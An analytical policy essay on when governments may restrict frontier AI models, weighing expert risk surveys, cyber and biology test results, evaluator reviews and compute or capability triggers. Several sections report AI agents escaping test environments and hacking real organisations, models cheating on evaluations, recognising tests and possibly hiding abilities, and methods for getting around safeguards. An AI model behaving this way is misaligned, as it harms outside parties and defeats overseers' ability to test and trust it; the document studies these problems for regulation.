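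A rough calculation compares this with the danger. The same institute's experts put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 5 per cent with rapid progress and 1 per cent with slow progress. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so the extra 4 percentage points amount to at least 32 million expected deaths. If rapid progress saved 1.15 million people from the three diseases in each of 20 years, it would prevent 23 million deaths. Including cancer, or slightly lowering the forecast of catastrophe, could make the deaths prevented exceed the expected deaths. Both figures greatly exceed what restricting a single model could change, because that would not turn rapid progress into slow progress.

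Restrictions may also weaken defenders. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Such an agent can help the software's owner repair the flaws or a criminal exploit them. Bengio and colleagues are uncertain which will benefit more, so an authority cannot assume that withholding a model makes computer networks safer.

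Another worry is that safety measures concentrate power. Bostrom imagines an extreme version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officials intervene when software detects suspicious behaviour. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world economic output. He acknowledges that despots could use such a system against their opponents, and he does not claim that the benefits outweigh this risk.

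Ordinary regulation can concentrate power too. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, warns in *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps* (2025) that large companies can afford compliance departments and small ones cannot. Yet he supports strict controls on abilities that create new threats, such as help with designing pathogens, and wants governments to leave tools such as scheduling software alone. Unrestricted progress does not clearly disperse power either. Assuming rapid AI progress, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of the eight largest democracies among today's top economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

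Finally, a country that restricts its own companies may fall behind other countries. Supporters of strict measures largely accept this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty and calls for coordination among all relevant companies and governments. Bostrom likewise thinks one actor's caution achieves little if less careful actors follow. He imagines that physicists in the Manhattan Project had found a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to settle the question. They might still have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Foreign competition is a strong objection to a national ban on a whole line of research. It matters less if a government wants to stop a hosted model from helping criminals in its own country and no foreign model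 is equally capable.

### Who has to prove what

In 2025, two groups of researchers disagreed about how much evidence a government needs before it regulates AI. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Science* that evidence should guide AI policy, and that policy should produce more evidence. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith.

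Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell responded to the broader demand for evidence-based policy in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argued that if a government must prove harm before it may regulate, ignorance benefits companies. Companies hold much of the evidence and can choose what to publish, and some harms are much harder to measure than others. The tobacco industry delayed regulation for decades by calling for more research. The paper therefore proposed 15 regulatory goals, most of them intended to uncover information.

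The two groups want similar measures but differ mainly over what should happen while evidence is missing. Police law suggests that the answer should depend on the measure. A duty to test a model or report incidents resembles investigating a suspicion. It burdens the developer less than a ban and gives the authority facts for a later forecast, so it should require less evidence. If the state had to prove a danger before it could demand a test, it might never find out whether there was one. But the argument about tobacco does not show that a legislature should permit a long suspension on the same thin evidence.

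A legislature can also make the developer prove safety, as the German Atomic Energy Act did for reactors. Developers usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British nuclear regulators formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Feakins and colleagues object that current safety cases for AI rely too heavily on the developer's failure to find problems in a finished model. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced its hazards at every stage of design, and a series of test flights without a crash would not be enough to show that it is safe. Requiring developers to prove safety achieves little if they can meet the requirement with a weak test.

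As a compromise, *Radical Optionality* proposes that the government avoid overregulation for now while building the information, expertise and legal powers to act quickly if the need becomes clear. This is attractive when events move slowly enough for the government to notice them, but it does not help once somebody has published the weights of a dangerous model.

### What experts and forecasters estimate

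Individual estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe vary widely. Bengio spoke in 2023 of a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 10 to 25 per cent for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put human extinction at about 50 per cent, without giving a date in that statement. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. These estimates are for different events and rest on different assumptions, so averaging them would be misleading.

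*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares AI researchers with the audience at a public event at Harvard. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high estimates, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. The Harvard audience answered an adapted version of the question with a mean of 50.5 per cent, though people who attend a discussion of extinction are more likely to worry about it already.

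Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), researchers' median dates for human-level AI differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question described it in terms of tasks and professions or as the full automation of labour.

The best-known forecasting exercise is now mainly of historical interest. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute paid 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, for good forecasts and persuasive arguments. The median specialist put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12 per cent, and the median superforecaster at about 2 per cent. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025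 and found the two groups about equally accurate, so their short-term record gives no reason to prefer either group's long-term figure.

The Forecasting Research Institute then asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to work through their reasons together. It reports that the concerned group predicted a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12 per cent.

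Since 2025 the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly over three years. Its questions cover the same kind of catastrophe as the tournament but separate slow from rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

| Who answered | Event | Estimate |
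|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | Median 5% |
| Specialists and superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | Medians 12% and about 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | The same | Median 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | The same | Median 10% |
| 272 AI experts, late 2025 | Catastrophe by 2030, broadly defined | Mean of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

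The last row looks much more alarming than the others, but it uses a broader definition of catastrophe than LEAP does. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts could revise their answers over three rounds. According to MIT's summary, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or harm such as the collapse of democratic norms, so the study's "10 per cent by 2030" is not an estimate of the chance of extinction. LEAP's catastrophe involves some 800 million deaths, and its experts gave it only a 1 per cent chance by 2030 even with rapid progress.

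The experts also disagree widely, which a median does not show. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in LEAP forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. On the mathematics question, a quarter of the experts gave 81 per cent and another quarter only 30 per cent. The panel has also had problems with its questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had to correct an early result because participants had predicted how other people would later judge AI progress, rather than how likely that progress was.

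A larger sample does not solve such problems. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question. Because the models learned from much of the same human writing, their answers are not independent, and their agreement may only reflect what people have written about the subject.

### What such numbers can support

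In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of this risk at all. An insurer can calculate the probability of a car accident from past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Forecasters have neither comparable past cases nor an accepted theory for human extinction by AI, so they can offer only personal judgment. A forecaster's good record on short-term questions does not show that they can tell a 1 per cent chance of extinction from one in a million.

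*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probability estimates on the grounds that people can be held to them later and that they can complement scenarios and other tools. Aryeh Englander raised a different objection in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's earlier name. If the forecasts are so unreliable, he asked, how can Narayanan and Kapoor be confident that restricting AI would increase the risk? He has a point, since ignorance does not favour either side. But a state usually has to justify restricting someone's freedom, and ignorance of the risk is a poor justification.

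Engineers have tried to replace personal judgment with calculation. For nuclear plants, they divide a possible accident into smaller failures, estimate the probability of each and combine the estimates. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain that this method is hard to apply to AI because it depends on listing most of the ways a system could fail, whereas a general-purpose model works in open-ended situations and its reasoning is opaque. Researchers have written increasingly detailed scenarios of AI catastrophe, but they have few methods for assigning probabilities to them.

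The surveys are therefore weak evidence for a forecast of how probable a catastrophe is. They cover all the AI systems that might be built over decades, while an order has to concern a particular model or a defined class. They also report conclusions without establishing the facts behind them. Even where an agency may rely on expert judgment, as Justice Powell suggested in the Benzene case, it can ask an individual expert to explain her reasons but cannot do that with a survey's median answer.

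The numbers are more useful to a legislature. They show that many specialists take the possibility seriously, and the LEAP scenarios indicate that much of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve, which people can monitor. But the numbers do not explain why people disagree about restrictions, since even the sceptics' 0.12 per cent is far above the break-even probability for extinction.

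### Loss of control and the collider test

The woman who sued over the collider lost because she could not explain coherently how it would destroy the Earth. People who warn about losing control of AI have a more coherent explanation. In their scenario, developers build a system that can plan over long periods and act without supervision, and training gives it goals that they did not intend. The system behaves well during tests, gains access to computers or money, and becomes too capable for people to stop. Critics can dispute each of these steps, and they know what evidence would count for or against most of them.

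Some steps already have partial support. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations. They also judged, from evidence up to December 2025, that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. Models have improved greatly since then, so that judgment may no longer hold for the newest ones. This is hard to check because there is no agreed method for evaluating loss of control, as the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

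The later steps are more contested. Training may produce goals that differ from the intended ones only in harmless ways, and a system with bad goals may still depend on people for electricity and chips. Yudkowsky and Soares regard disaster as nearly certain if anyone builds such a system with current methods, which is a much stronger claim than the evidence for the earlier steps supports. But the collider test requires only a possibility that follows from accepted premises and that experts cannot exclude.

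AI specialists are also divided over the risk of catastrophe, whereas most physicists considered the black-hole scenario refuted. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI catastrophe speculative and have reasons to doubt it, but they have not shown it to be impossible. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 38 per cent of respondents in a 2023 survey gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. With that much disagreement, nobody can say that science has all but ruled out the harm.

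Physicists could also point to cosmic rays and dense stars as evidence that particle colliders were safe, but nobody has a comparable record for machines more capable than people. Without one, developers can't offer the strongest reassurance they could have given, and people who warn of catastrophe have no past case to cite.

Whether a collider creates a dangerous black hole depends on physical laws that no government can change, but loss of control of an AI system depends partly on how developers train it, what access they give it and how they respond to early signs of trouble. A warning about AI can therefore lead people to reduce the risk, and if the harm never occurs, that would not prove the warning was foolish. Researchers can also learn about stronger AI systems by studying weaker ones first, as long as the two are alike in the respects that matter.

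As at CERN, many of the people who understand the system best work for the organisation that wants to run it. AI companies also have a commercial interest in the result and often keep important information secret. Some of their leaders warn of catastrophe, but these warnings may be admissions against their own interest or advertising for a powerful product, so an authority should give them little weight without evidence that outsiders can examine.

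By the standards of the collider decision, a state would have to investigate loss of control and consider suitable precautions, rather than dismiss it as an irrelevant prophecy. But an authority that wants to suspend a particular model under a general power to avert danger still needs a danger forecast based on facts about what that model can do and how it could harm people.

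## Judging the evidence about a model

An authority that wants to suspend a model needs a forecast of harm, and most evidence about a model supplies only part of one. Evaluators can measure the model's abilities and observe how it behaves unprompted. To forecast criminal misuse, the authority must combine those abilities with facts about who could misuse the model, who the victims would be, and what harm would follow. To forecast loss of control, it must know both how the model behaves unprompted and how well its developers contain it. Expert surveys about AI in general provide none of these facts.

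### What a hacking test can establish

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, tests models on simulated computer networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of them, a small, weakly defended company network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI estimated that the whole attack would take people 20 hours.

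AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the help of a security company. Earlier networks had contained a weak path for models to find, but the designers planted none in this one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that the two OpenAI models had taken over the network in every completed run without human help. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model with a 75 per cent success rate would succeed 12 times in a row only about 3 per cent of the time, so luck is a poor explanation. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, which most criminals could afford.

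The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI reports in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public versions would do. Zorz describes further limits in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Protective software was running, but neither people nor an AI system responded to the attack. The network was small, had no real users and did not use the cloud services that most organisations rely on. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. However, a larger budget or a person guiding the model might have made the attacks faster or more successful.

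The test therefore shows that, without safeguards, these models can take over a small, well-secured network that nobody is watching. An authority cannot conclude from this that customers will do the same with the public version, or that a hospital's security staff would fail to notice such an attack.

Other tests show that a model that succeeds on one network can still fail elsewhere. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports on tests that included real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

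*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in Claude Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The review relied on public evidence, so it could not settle questions that require Anthropic's own records. The distinction between exploiting and finding flaws is still useful to an authority, which has to name the harm it expects. A model that is much better at exploiting flaws threatens organisations that are slow to repair known ones, but a claim that it will expose many unknown flaws needs separate evidence.

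### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Tests of biological knowledge have a similar weakness, because someone who gets correct answers from a model may still fail in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 153 novices to do laboratory work with either AI models or ordinary internet access alone, then comparing how many in each group completed a core set of biology tasks.

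The AI models made no significant difference. About 5 per cent of the people with AI completed the set, compared with about 7 per cent of those without it. The trial's control group made it possible to measure how much the technology changed the outcome, whereas Freiburg's police could not measure the effect of street drinking.

These percentages amount to only four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could have missed a real effect. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a large help). The trial also used mid-2025 models and people with little training. It is good evidence against a forecast that those models would turn novices into capable biologists, but it provides little evidence about late-2026 models or about a trained biologist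 who needs help with one difficult step.

### The agents that left their test environments

Until the summer of 2026, the evidence about what models do unprompted came only from experiments. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal test environments, and that some hacked into real systems while trying to complete a task.

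In the best-known case, an OpenAI agent under test hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. On 18 August OpenAI said it would slow its development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems (X-Risk Daily, *X-Risk Weekly*, 2026). OpenAI has said Astra was not involved. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking one year since the book of that name, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) date the first escapes at OpenAI to May. They add that the company disclosed the problem only at the end of July, and that an outside investigation in August showed it to be much worse than the first announcements had implied. They campaign for a halt to such research and so have an interest in presenting the events as alarming, but the delay matters in any case, because an authority that relied on the developer's announcements would have known nothing for about two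 months.

Government testers at AISI also disclosed an incident in which AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people ..." during a routine hacking test. The institute later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software or suppliers they trust. It has since changed the security of its tests. Testing a model that can hack may itself endanger outsiders, even though police law treats testing as the mild response to a suspicion.

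The confirmed harms are intrusions into other organisations' systems and unsanctioned action against real people. They are far from a catastrophe, but German police law counts them as harm to public safety. "Before any harm" therefore no longer describes AI agents in general. It still describes the disasters people fear most, and it can describe a new model that nobody has yet run outside a secure environment.

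The incidents make some forecasts much easier. When several companies have similar accidents within a few months, an authority has experience with capable agents working on difficult tasks in poorly sealed environments. In September, AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A forecast that such agents will again break into other people's computers is now based on facts and could support a rule on how developers must contain them.

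An agent that hacks a company to finish its task has shown that it can get past some controls. Showing that it could resist everyone who then tried to shut it down would require other evidence. The hack also does not support a forecast of human extinction, which is a separate harm with its own probability.

### From an ability to a harm

Suppose a model can carry out a serious attack. The harm still depends on how many people try, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. In Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the expected harm from one kind of attack is the product of the three:

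expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the harm from each success. The model is responsible only for the increase over what attackers would have done without it.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage. The expected harm is $200 million. If an AI model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the expected harm rises to $450 million, and the model accounts for $250 million of it. A test on a simulated network provides some evidence about the success rate but none about the number of attempts or the damage per success.

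An attack usually has several steps, and all of them must work. If each of five steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 33 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, that rises to about 77 per cent. Modest improvements at every step can therefore more than double the attack's chance of success. A single step the model cannot perform, such as getting past an alert security team, can reduce that chance to almost nothing.

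Even the present level of harm is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for global damage from cybercrime, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI's 2024 figure, which covers only losses that victims reported to it, is $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of that estimate. The researchers chose illustrative values for the paper's other inputs. They found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to produce a usable number.

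Existing methods do not fill this gap, according to Jackson and colleagues. Companies already calculate their risk from hackers, but the usual methods were designed for human attackers whose abilities change slowly, not for an AI system that attacks on its own or improves within months. Two other methods have been proposed, though neither is settled yet. One is to describe particular scenarios and estimate the harm from each. The other is to use a Bayesian network, which links the steps of a scenario by conditional probabilities that analysts can revise as test results and incidents come in.

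An authority can still make some forecasts without this calculation, because German courts do not require a percentage. But it should be able to support each link with facts. For hacking, it can draw on decades of experience with criminals and find out who has access to the model. If the developer offers the model only through its own service, the strength of the safeguards matters a great deal. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique for getting around the safeguards of even the best-defended systems.

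Access also widens with time. AISI found that two recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If the gap holds, an open-weight model with the same hacking ability will become available for anyone to download between about March and June 2027. An authority can reasonably expect this while checking whether the gap is changing, and potential victims have a date to prepare by.

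### Tests that miss what a model can do

A model that takes over a network has shown that it can, but one that fails may only have had too little time, money or help. AISI found that raising the limit on the computing power an agent may use during a test changes the agent's measured ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are therefore good evidence that it is weaker than its successors, but poor evidence that no attacker could get further with it.

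Evaluators can also run out of difficult tasks. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, the evaluation organisation METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR (2026) could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results. It still judged, partly from what it knew about earlier models, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. That judgment is reasonable, but it assumes that a trend will continue, and trends are least helpful for assessing the risk of a sudden jump in abilities.

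Some errors make a model look more capable than it is. AISI found models cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. A model that reaches the goal through a loophole may lack the skill the test was meant to measure, so evaluators have to read the record of what it did as well as the score. The cheating is also evidence of how the model behaves when a shortcut is available.

Evidence about a model is harder to judge when the model recognises that it is being tested. AISI once put an agent in a closed environment and tried to hide who was running it. The agent still identified the institute by name, reconstructed part of its research history and inferred who one of the human operators was. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic listed among the limits of its assessment that models might notice tests more often than it believed, and might have stronger hidden abilities.

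A model may behave well in a test because it has detected that people are watching, so good behaviour is weaker evidence than bad behaviour. If a model attacks an outside system during a test, the attack happened regardless of what the model believed about its situation, although an authority should ask whether it mistook the target for a simulation. Records of ordinary use are more informative, as are signs that the model's stated reasons differ from its actual ones, but the developer usually holds both.

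### Relying on the developer's own evidence

Developers know their models best but lose money if an authority restricts those models. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) as low in July 2026. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

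Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

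If a model is assessed as safe because it is weak, an authority cannot rely on that assessment for a stronger successor and needs to do a new one.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR kept its conclusions.

In November METR had much better access but published less of what it saw. It examined extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic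 risk from the July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic has a legitimate interest in keeping its secrets, and some of them could help other developers move faster. But a court could hardly review a forecast if neither the judges nor the authority had seen the facts behind it. The authority needs its own access, under a duty of confidentiality, and should not have to rely on an evaluator's conclusion. Anthropic has since given METR and two other organisations what CyberScoop describes as "employee-like access" to its models, which helps the evaluators but does not give the authority access.

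In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that auditors often have nothing precise to check, because companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra, who helped write METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, wants outside researchers to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge whether the evaluators did good work.

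The timing of assessments also matters, because most evaluators examine one model shortly before its public release, while the 2026 incidents happened during testing inside organisations. In its June progress report, METR (2026) called periodic reviews of a whole company much more promising for detecting misalignment.

Outside confirmation can strengthen a developer's own warning. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it rated the model "Critical", the highest level on its scale for hacking ability. AISI's results on Zero Energy support that rating, so an authority does not have to rely on the company's judgment alone.

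### What it means when a test flags a model

Suppose that 5 per cent of new models are truly dangerous. A test catches 90 per cent of these but also flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

About 32 per cent of the flagged models (45 of 140) are dangerous. The test classifies 90 per cent of all models correctly, yet about two out of three warnings are false because harmless models are much more common than dangerous ones. A model that passes has a 0.6 per cent chance of being dangerous.

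A flagged model has a 32 per cent chance of being dangerous, but a dangerous model may never hurt anyone. If one dangerous model in ten would cause the harm before somebody stopped it, the probability that a flagged model causes the harm is about 3.2 per cent.

An authority that has measured a test's error rates and the share of dangerous models can make a forecast about a particular model without knowing whether that model is dangerous. This can look like a mere suspicion, because the model either has the dangerous ability now or does not, and a better test could settle the question. In the dog cases of 2002, the Federal Administrative Court refused to let the gravity of an attack make up for missing facts of this kind. But the court also complained that it had no meaningful statistics, which this authority does have.

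The authority then compares the 3.2 per cent probability with the threshold that the sliding scale sets for the harm in question. In the earlier example of a $500 million delay that halves the risk, the break-even probability for 10,000 deaths was 1 per cent, so the authority has good grounds to find a danger and order the delay. If the worst outcome were $1 billion in economic damage, the delay would be worthwhile only if the harm were certain, and the same flag would justify little more than further tests.

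Nobody has measured whether 5 per cent of models are dangerous. There are few frontier models, and no one has a reliable list of which ones were dangerous. If the real share is 1 per cent, a flagged model has only an 8 per cent chance of being dangerous, and if it is 20 per cent, the chance is 69 per cent. An official who chooses among these shares by instinct still has only a suspicion, even if it is expressed as a number. In that case, more severe harm is a reason to test faster and, if a statute allows it, to limit access in the meantime.

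Suppose a second test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent. A model that fails both tests then has an 81 per cent chance of being dangerous, while one that fails the first and passes the second is back at the original 5 per cent. But if the model can detect both tests, or both have the same loophole, their errors are not independent and the second result adds much less information. The second test should therefore come from different evaluators who use a different method.

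## Writing the threshold into a general rule

A town can write a rule for all old poplars because anybody can recognise one. Dangerous AI models are harder to recognise in advance. A rule for them needs a trigger, a feature that determines which models it covers and that can be applied before evaluators have examined every model. Legislators and researchers have suggested three triggers: the computing power used in training, an ability the model has shown in tests, and an estimate of the harm it will cause.

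The EU and three American states have made their rules by statute, so they can cover models that pose only a risk.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and California, New York and Illinois use 10²⁶. Running together, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach the EU's threshold in about 12 days and the states' threshold in nearly four months.

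A major advantage of this trigger is that it works early. *Recital 112* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that developers allocate computing power before they train a model. A developer can therefore notify the authorities before the model is finished. The count also doesn't depend on how the model behaves in a test.

A compute threshold measures how much computation went into training a model, not what the model can do. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a think-tank commentary by Maldonado, lists several ways a capable model can stay below the threshold. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Newer reasoning models also use much of their computing power when they answer questions, which a count of training operations misses. The threshold also catches a large model even if its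 developer has removed every dangerous ability.

Over time, a fixed compute threshold covers more harmless models and misses more dangerous ones. The US government first used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. According to Maldonado, Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI expects roughly 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Meanwhile, training becomes more efficient. If developers need only a third as much compute each year to reach the same ability, one that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take little more than 10²⁵ in two years, so a dangerous model can fall below the threshold.

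### Demonstrated capability

A capability trigger applies once tests show that a model can do a specified dangerous thing. AI companies already have such triggers in their safety frameworks, their policies on what they will do if a model becomes dangerous.

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues compared how three companies worded their thresholds for hacking. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws. It reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if its help with attacks leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic had no threshold for hacking, because its February 2026 policy dropped the category, which an earlier version had left undefined.

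This difference mattered in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI rated the model "High", introduced safeguards and started a restricted-access programme. Claude Mythos Preview later completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from the 3 that AISI first reported. Anthropic's policy did not require a response, so any restriction was voluntary.

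Company frameworks are vague in other ways too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a short document would score badly.

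A legislator could replace these policies with a common test. Anterola and colleagues propose that a model should need stronger safeguards once it can complete the 32-step attack at all. They fix the amount of text the model may process in each attempt. They also require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, to keep one lucky attempt from triggering the safeguards.

That safeguard does not work, because the researchers' method puts the lower end above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has about a 10 per cent chance of triggering the rule in 10 attempts and a 63 per cent chance in 100. The rule therefore has to fix the number of attempts, as the researchers also recommend, and ideally set a minimum success rate as well.

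A capability trigger can still restrict a harmless model, such as one that succeeds only against undefended simulations. It misses models that hide their abilities, models that evaluators tested with too small a budget, and any ability nobody has written a test for.

A threshold based on a test score goes out of date when the test becomes too easy. Models now solve about 93 per cent of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, so it no longer separates strong models from weaker ones. A statute can deal with this by naming the ability and leaving an agency to update the test. Vague wording can also go out of date. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that the literal wording of its upper threshold for biological and chemical weapons already covered Claude Opus 4.7 and many other models. It thought the literal reading missed the risk it had in mind and planned to revise the text. A company can reinterpret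 its own policy this way, but a developer facing a fine under a statute is entitled to rely on what the statute says.

### Estimated expected harm

The third trigger is the yearly harm that a model adds to what attackers would have done anyway. Anterola and colleagues multiply their estimate of this harm by an exposure factor *s*, which depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a service open to the public, lower if only vetted customers have access, and possibly higher if anyone can download the weights.

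They estimate that a publicly available model with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime. As a limit they take $1 billion, a figure from California's AI law. The model stays within the limit if

*s* × $67.9 billion < $1 billion,

so *s* must be below about 0.015. In other words, safeguards and access controls would have to cut exposure to 1.5 per cent of what it would be with public access.

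The result depends on inputs that nobody has measured. Estimates of the present damage from cybercrime differ tenfold, and moving from the lowest to the highest reduces the permitted exposure from 7.4 to 0.74 per cent. About $49.7 billion of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, and the calculation leaves out the help AI gives defenders against them. Even with the lowest estimate of present damage and no added harm from these common crimes, public access would cause about $3.7 billion of extra damage, which still exceeds the limit. That conclusion depends on illustrative figures for how much AI helps attackers.

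The comparison with California's law is also loose, as the paper acknowledges. The law's $1 billion figure applies to a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a year's total of mostly small crimes. A rule based on the annual total would treat a model that enables a million petty frauds the same as one that might cause a single disaster. It would also miss any harm the analysts left out, such as biological attacks, for which they have no usable number.

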